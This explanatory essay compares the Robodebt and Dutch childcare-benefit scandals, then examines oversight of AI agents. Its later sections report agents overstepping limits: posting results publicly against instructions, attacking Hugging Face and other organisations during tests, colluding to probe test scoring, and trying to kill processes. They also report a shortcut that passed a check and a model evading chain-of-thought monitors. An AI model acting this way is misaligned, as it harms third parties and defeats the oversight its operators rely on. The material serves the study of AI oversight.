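On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging tax data could not prove a debt. The tribunal was independent of the department and could overturn its decisions. Carney had asked the department to explain its legal position and invited it to the hearing. Nobody from the department attended, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

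The department found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it continued averaging other people's incomes. Carney made four more such decisions, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning averaging as proof of a debt and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. The department used this disagreement among tribunal members to justify continuing the practice.

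The department could have asked the tribunal's second tier to settle the question, but that tier's decisions, unlike the first tier's, were usually public. In May 2018 someone at the department recommended against challenging a decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department also failed to tell the tribunal about its earlier losses when new cases came up, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

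Some senior officials did not know about the rulings. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department's secretary, its most senior official, had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, but nobody told the secretary about them.

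In November 2019, almost five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action for the victims in the same month. In 2020 the government decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Justice Murphy (2021) formally declared debts based only on averaging invalid in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

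### What the Dutch model decided and what people decided

In the Dutch scandal, officials, lawmakers and judges made the decisions that turned small errors into ruinous debts. There was also a discriminatory algorithm, and the scandal is often described as its work. The main account is *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

Since 2005 the Dutch tax administration has paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents have had to pay part of the cost themselves. Until 2011 its computers were so inadequate that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later, by which time the parents had spent the money on childcare.

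A new system let officials check more claims before payment. Its risk-classification model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications. Officials then checked these by hand and could ask for more documents. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had used applicants' nationality for an indicator of "Dutch citizenship". The authority judged this improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

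The model chose which applications to examine, but other decisions determined what happened to the parents:

| Decision | Who or what made it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Which single applications to check | The risk model | Extra manual checks and requests for documents |
| Which groups of parents to check | Officials who suspected a childcare provider of fraud | Payments stopped, sometimes without warning, before anyone had investigated the individual parents |
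| What to do about an error | Officials, with the courts' approval | Parents had to repay the whole year's allowance |
| Whether to grant a personal payment plan | Officials | If they suspected malice or gross negligence, the debt was due in 24 equal monthly instalments |

Suppose a mother received €12,000 for a year and should have contributed €1,500 herself, but paid only €1,300. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she had to repay all €12,000. Without a payment plan, she would have owed €500 a month for two years. In 2014 the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, here €200. The allowance was largest for families with the lowest incomes, so they generally faced the largest debts. Officials could seize parents' cars and force the sale of their homes.

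Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents the model selected would still have lost a year's allowance over a missing signature. The change also wouldn't have protected parents whom officials had singled out because of their childcare provider. If officials had reclaimed money only in proportion to the error, a discriminatory check would still have been wrong but much less likely to bankrupt anyone.

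The group investigations followed a public outcry in 2013 over a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using false addresses. Officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, although no data supported these numbers. Even on that assumption, one parent in five in these groups had done nothing wrong. In one case, known as CAF 11, officials continued the investigation after concluding that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare provider.

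The tax administration also had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing incorrectly awarded benefits. It therefore had little reason to consider whether an error was innocent.

### Fifteen years of Dutch warnings

Two parts of the Council of State appear in this history, one that advises the government on proposed laws and another that is the highest court for disputes over benefits.

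| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The Council of State recommends a hardship clause for extreme cases | The cabinet declines because exceptions would hold up mass processing |
| 2009 | The government's lawyer advises that a lower allowance is possible and officials should judge each case on its merits, though the strict rule is "arguable" | The tax administration chooses the strict rule |
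| Late 2012 | Officials warn state secretary Frans Weekers about full recovery from one group of parents | The Council of State leaves full recovery intact, and Weekers agrees to it |
| 2013 and 2014 | Officials and parents tell the social affairs minister about the high repayments | The rule stays |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only unpaid contributions | Officials at the social affairs ministry oppose the change |
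| March 2017 | An official at the tax administration argues for compensating the CAF 11 parents | Nobody tells the state secretary |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families in CAF 11 | The government treats the case as an isolated one |
| June 2019 | Leaders of the tax administration recognise that it wrongly treated CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters | Forced collection in similar cases continues until November |
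| October 2019 | The Council of State ends the "all or nothing" rule | Proportionate repayments begin on 25 December |

The law did not require the strict rule. The tax administration chose it and asked the courts to confirm it. After they did, officials told Weekers that there was no other legal option. But the courts' acceptance of the strict reading did not necessarily rule out a milder one, and ministers could have proposed changing the law. The inquiry found that administrators and judges had reinforced each other for years, and it criticised parliament for passing such an inflexible law.

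Individual objections were a poor safeguard. The tax administration handled them slowly, and the reviewers were not independent of those who had made the decisions. Caseworkers thought it unlikely that a parent had acted in good faith. Officials refused around two-thirds of applications for personal payment plans on suspicion of malice or gross negligence, commonly because a parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped. Often no second official checked the refusal.

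A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how this could have happened. Digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help completing forms while stricter laws raised the penalty for mistakes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

### Why winning an appeal did not correct the rule

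The tribunal made 431 decisions against averaging, about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. If each had cancelled an average debt, they would have cost the Australian government about A$1.8 million, compared with the A$751 million it collected. The appeals therefore created little financial pressure, because a department can afford to lose every appeal if it keeps applying the rule to everyone who doesn't appeal. Nothing suggests that officials made this calculation.

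The tribunal's reasoning mattered more than the number of reversals. Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt, and that reasoning applied to every debt that relied on averaged income, so one such ruling was reason enough to examine the averaging rule. When a platform reverses the removal of a post, by contrast, the mistake may concern only that post.

The department could also have tested the rule quickly. If half of the averaged debts were wrong, a random sample of ten would have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one error. Its officers knew how to investigate a file because they had done so before Robodebt. The scheme lasted as long as it did because people with the power to stop it did not act on the evidence.

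In the department's defence, a first-tier tribunal decision did not bind it in other cases, and some tribunal members accepted averaging. An agency could hardly operate if it suspended a programme after every lost case. But the department could have appealed if it believed Carney was wrong. Instead, it accepted his decision for one person without applying his reasoning to anyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that this "shielded" the government from bad publicity.

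The Dutch case shows that taking a dispute to the highest court does not always help either. The court's 2012 ruling made the strict rule harder to change, and the court corrected it only in October 2019. Ministers had decided to work out a proportionate rule two weeks before the 2019 ruling, so the change was not solely the court's doing. Appeals can correct a rule only if the ruling reaches people who have the authority and a duty to apply it to other cases, and those people must also review past cases. Australia was eventually able to cancel its averaged debts without waiting for each person to appeal.

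Australia has since tried to close this gap. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Under the legislation, as Kyrou describes it, the tribunal's president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems, and the tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have significant implications for government policy. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can rule on important questions, and most other members must then consider its decision in similar cases. The law also revived a council that had lost its funding in 2015–16 and that monitors the whole system.

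Kyrou thought it likely that these rules would have brought Robodebt to the president's attention by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle. In theory, an agency could do this whenever a strong case came up, paying each applicant while keeping its own rule. The duty to report systemic problems is therefore especially important, because it doesn't depend on a case reaching a decision.

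The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended creating a body to audit automated decisions and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind them. Agencies would normally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, which would limit the harm during a slow appeal. Departments would have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not, to keep unwelcome advice from remaining a draft indefinitely. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but not a separate proposal to make Cabinet documents easier to obtain.

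### What money repaid and what it could not

The first Robodebt settlement, in 2021, finished reversing the debts themselves. The government refunded the A$751 million and gave up the roughly A$1 billion it had not yet collected. It also paid A$112 million, which Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs. After about A$12.6 million in costs, this left roughly A$250 for each of about 394,000 eligible people, based on figures in NSW Courts' *Federal Court Labels Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme a “Massive… Stuff-Up”*. Almost a third of the people in the class action received no payment, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

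When Murphy approved that settlement, he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case with a claim of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of public power. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. The government must also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Lawyers Weekly's *Australia’s largest class action settlement to be assessed despite objections* calls it the country's largest class action settlement.

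The two settlements cost the government about A$660 million on top of the refunds, nearly as much as the scheme had collected. If the 433,000 people shared the new compensation equally, each would get about A$1,000 after A$35 million went to the company that financed the lawsuit. Individual payments will differ because people had to register and the harm varied greatly.

Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering Robodebt caused. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of a victim's death.

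The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, having pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family (DutchNews.nl, 2021). By then, some parents had lost their jobs, marriages, health or homes, and the authorities had taken hundreds of children from affected families. Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, according to *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024). One couple who had testified at the second inquiry were still fighting to bring their children home from foster care, which would not make up for the years the family had spent apart.

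### What EU law now requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

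A fully automated Robodebt in Europe would have needed one of these exceptions. But a right to contest would not have been enough, since Australians already had one. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) points out that the GDPR's stricter rules cover only solely automated decisions. Much of the Dutch scandal might therefore have fallen outside Article 22, because officials checked the files and decided on repayment. The paper recommends keeping records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. Even a perfect explanation of the calculation would not have revealed the legal advice of December 2014 to a victim of Robodebt.

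Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop the system. High-risk uses include deciding whether a public authority should grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. But a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

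Even then, the duties may not apply to a scheme like Robodebt. Dividing a year's income by 26 is ordinary arithmetic and probably does not count as AI under the act. The Dutch model learned from examples, so it probably would count. But an official who could override the model's selections would still have had to follow the "all or nothing" rule.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, covers both simple programs and AI in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says oversight matters most while a system is running, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. It recommends that a welfare system alert a human when income records conflict with what someone declared. Robodebt treated such conflicts as debts. The EDPS also warns that overseers often lack real authority. For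 example, when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, deals more with what happens after a decision. It covers whether an institution investigates the root cause of failures and uses feedback from the people affected to update the system. Staff should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. Auditors should examine a set share of past decisions, such as 10 percent, including favourable and unfavourable ones. A system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use.

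These measures address several of the failures in both scandals, but the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and does not bind national benefits agencies. It also has no item on reopening old cases. An institution could meet every point on it, find the cause of an error and repair the system, but still leave the debts in place for everyone who had not appealed.

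## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Robodebt applied the same wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people, so one ruling against it could in principle have settled every case. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work rarely has a single rule to examine. Suppose the owner of the shoe shop asks an agent to deal with last month's unpaid invoices. The agent searches the shop's email, opens 40 files, corrects a spreadsheet, pays two suppliers, deletes some files that look like duplicates and writes to a customer who owes money. Next month it may do the same job with different tools and in a different order.

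### No single decision to score

A bank can eventually label a card payment as fraudulent or honest, but no single label fits the invoice job, because most steps may be right, a few wrong but harmless, and one wrong and expensive. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh trace the difficulty to users giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the procedure. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make mistakes at either stage.

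Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

Checking only the final result is quick but can miss a bad procedure. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong",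 and the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong number on another set of flies.

Some mistakes are hard to see even in the agent's steps. In another of the laboratory's tasks, agents label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible.

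In medicine, a wrong step can hurt someone even if the final answer is right. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese hospital, giving AI systems only the information available at each point. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2 percent included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Mostly the systems had left out something urgent or settled on a conclusion too early. These were old cases, so no patient was in danger, but a hospital that scored only the final diagnosis would have counted all these runs as successes.

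### What a log must hold

To review a procedure, people need a record of it. Card payment records have fixed fields such as the amount and the time, but Passi and Singh found that an agent's records are often scattered across its plans, its memory and the histories of the tools it used.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) lists the intermediate steps that need governing: the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses, the tasks it passes to other agents, its requests for human approval and changes to the set of agents and tools. In the paper's design, the software that carries the agent's requests to its tools writes the audit record, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's own explanations can be incomplete or wrong.

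For the invoice job, a usable log would need to contain:

- the owner's instructions and the limits on what the agent could do
- the version of the model and of each tool
- every action in order, with its exact inputs, its result and the time
- everything the agent read, as well as everything it changed
- the earlier version of whatever it changed or deleted
- every approval, with the name of the person who gave it

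A log that records only changes would not reveal that an agent had opened staff medical certificates while looking for invoices. Reversing a change requires the earlier version. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

A complete log may be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the agents answered 100 such questions a day, reading every log would take 48 hours, or a full working day for six people.

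A program can do part of the reading if a written specification states in advance what the agents may do, as in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design. The program compares the log with the specification and picks out any forbidden action. This check would not have caught the fruit-fly shortcut, in which every step could have been permissible. Passi and Singh want the makers of agents to let a user click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They also advise organisations to secure retention periods, access to logs and a right to independent review before adopting an agent. An organisation that asks for these only after an accident may be unable to review what happened, like the appeals bodies that cannot get a removed post from the platform.

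### Which actions an agent can take back

The harm from one wrong action varies much more for an agent than for a payment system, so the average harm per decision is a poor guide to how fast people must react. Sorting the actions by whether anyone can undo them is more useful.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version | Yes | Whatever people did with the wrong version |
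| Deleting a file that has a backup | Mostly | The loss of work done since the backup |
| Deleting a file without a backup | Usually not | The whole loss |
| Paying a supplier | It depends on the payment method | A loss for somebody, if the money has moved on |
| Sending a message | No, although a correction can follow | What the recipient read and did |
| Disclosing data | No | Other people's copies |

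A disclosure can become permanent very quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a better way to train a small language model, which was the task in a public contest. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. A model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic produced one of them. This disclosure probably hurt nobody, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customers' bank details.

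Undoing one step in a chain of actions may not undo the next. If an agent enters a wrong price in a spreadsheet and then sends quotes to 300 customers, restoring the spreadsheet doesn't withdraw the quotes.

Operators can make some irreversible actions reversible. For example, they can have the agent move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold its messages for ten minutes before sending them. This gives people time to react, provided that someone checks before the delay ends. For actions that nobody can delay or undo, such as publishing confidential data, operators still need to prohibit the action or require a person's approval beforehand.

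### Software as the best case for reversal

Programmers have unusually good tools for undoing mistakes. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can examine before somebody merges it into the shared code. Version control records who changed which lines, and if the change causes trouble, a developer can "revert" it and restore the old code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this process at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

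| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a program reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per developer was 2.09 times its early 2025 level. Not all of this increase was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They treat the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

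Human reviewers worked more than before but could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so if 11 in every 100 had previously gone without human review, about 99 in every 310 did by the end, a ninefold rise in their number.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden increase in broken code, since developers would have had to revert much of it. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to fix the AI's code. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to add a new feature there.

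But the revert rate counts only the defects that someone notices and chooses to revert. If d is the share of changes with a defect and s is the share of those that developers revert, the revert rate is

d × s

Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 monthly changes are defective and developers revert half of those. The revert rate is 1 percent, and ten defective changes stay in the code. Output then rises to 2,090 changes a month, 4 percent of them defective, and developers revert only a quarter of the defective ones. The revert rate is still 1 percent, but about 63 defective changes now stay in the code each month.

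Nothing suggests that this happened at the company, but its revert rate can't rule it out. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and developers may repair a bad change instead of reverting it, especially once other code depends on it. To measure quality directly, the company could ask experienced engineers to review a random sample of merged changes without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote each one, though a small sample would give only a rough estimate.

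Studies of other projects differ on how much people still review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular software projects, although someone may have read them without recording a review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review. One likely reason for the difference is that a few huge projects can dominate the first study's total but would hardly affect the second study's median.

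Projects that did skip reviews were selective. They merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25 percent of bug fixes. Developers may see tests as low-risk, since customers never use them. But a test that passes code it should fail weakens a safeguard that other changes rely on.

The number of comments is also an uncertain sign of human attention, because agents may have written many of them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents had written 72 percent of the review comments in its data.

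### Reviewers who lose practice

Even a reviewer with a good log and enough time must understand the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they have to step in mainly for the rare, difficult cases.

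Mitchell and colleagues describe two kinds of decline. Within a working day, people who keep approving an agent's requests stop reading them. Over months or years, they may forget how to do the work, or never learn it. Later review can help with the daily fatigue, because a reviewer can choose when to open a case, but it doesn't help with the loss of skill. If nobody at the shoe shop has done the accounts by hand for three years, the person who checks last month's invoices may not recognise a mistake.

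Poor supervision can also affect the next version of an agent, because developers train many models on people's approvals and ratings. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries over careful work.

This position paper reviews other research, and part of its evidence comes from self-reports or from tasks such as essay writing. The decline it describes is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much skill the supervisors of agents lose. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. People could still learn where a particular agent tends to fail, but only if they find out about its failures.

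Planting known errors in the agent's work is one way to tell whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a month's logs, and the reviewer catches 14 of them along with 35 real ones. If the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer caught about 70 percent of the real errors too, so there were about 50 and the reviewer missed about 15. The manager doesn't need to know in advance which of the agent's entries are wrong, but the method works only for the kinds of error that the manager thinks of planting, and someone has to remove the planted errors afterwards.

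Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, breaks, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits if the agent's work is approved. They want organisations to compare agents' summaries with the raw logs. Some of their proposals, such as timing each review, amount to workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the page open for longer.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

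AI companies have been slow to discover what their own agents had done. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

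Investigators could still reconstruct a good deal from the records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If the messages and files were as long on average as Magentic-One's messages, one person would need more than 370 hours to read them.

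Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of the earliest breach three to four months after it happened. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press.

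A company may disclose a breach publicly long after discovering it, and the victim may learn of it at some point in between. For the victim, the wait until somebody tells them matters most, because they can't change passwords or check for stolen data before then. A complete log shortens this wait only if somebody reads it and contacts the victim.

### Programs that watch agents

Since people can't read every log in time, companies increasingly use other AI systems to monitor agents. A simple monitor checks each action separately and blocks the forbidden ones. OpenAI found this insufficient for a model that works by itself for hours or days, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something OpenAI would not have approved. After several incidents during internal use, OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence. If the monitor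 detects that the model may be crossing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue.

Judging actions one at a time also produces many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a session of 200 harmless actions has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Users who get false alarms this often will soon start clicking "continue" without checking the flagged action.

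OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a catch rate. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. A severity rating based on the actual outcome can understate the harm an action could have caused. OpenAI also reported no serious incidents in the several weeks after it restored access, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected one.

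The alert also goes to a user who wants the agent to finish the job, which conflicts with Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate the two roles. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. An operator that relies on such a user for safety puts that user in the moral crumple zone.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use for outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors can read a model's "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem, but Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that text. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI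 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor. The drop could reflect better behaviour, a monitor that missed more misconduct, or both. OpenAI's other tests point to better behaviour, but an outsider would need a set of known violations to tell the two explanations apart.

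Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Some outside experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

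If an agent's reasoning became unreadable, reviewers could still use a log of its actions to see, for example, that it had paid the wrong supplier, whatever it had written beforehand. But they would lose evidence of why it did so, much as prosecutors of spoofers would have had a harder case without the traders' instructions to their programmers. Reviewers would also lose warnings, since a plan may appear in the reasoning before the agent acts on it.

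### Whether agents should act first

The case for letting agents act under supervision is strongest when most of their actions are easy to undo. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each action in a session of 200, the approvals would take 100 minutes and remove much of the reason for using an agent. If only five of the actions are irreversible, approving those takes two and a half minutes, and the person is more likely to read five requests than 200. The software company's experience suggests that this approach can work at scale without a visible collapse in quality.

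The argument against it is that supervision may not work in practice. The supervisor may lack the skill or time to follow the agent, and the monitor may miss what matters. Agents can also reach other people's systems, where the operator has no backup to restore. Sorting actions in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems were not supposed to have access to them. A limit that the agent cannot change, such as having no payment details or no internet connection, is safer than a supervisor's promise to watch, but engineers can set it up wrongly.

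*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations and found that people were writing fewer review comments per thousand lines, including on code with no sign of AI use. Reviewers looked at AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The decline in comments may therefore be due more to reviewers having too much to read in general than to a special trust in AI. Longer code that needs fewer comments per line would also produce the decline.

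Stepping in also carries risks. Chen and colleagues gave an AI system feedback on its first error in their medical cases. Telling it only to reconsider fixed 24.8 percent of the errors, while a specific correction with reasons fixed 73.6 percent. But within the next two decision points, 30.2 percent of runs contained a new potentially unsafe decision after a specific correction, compared with 19.7 percent after an instruction only to reconsider. A supervisor who corrects an agent therefore has to check its next few steps as well, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.
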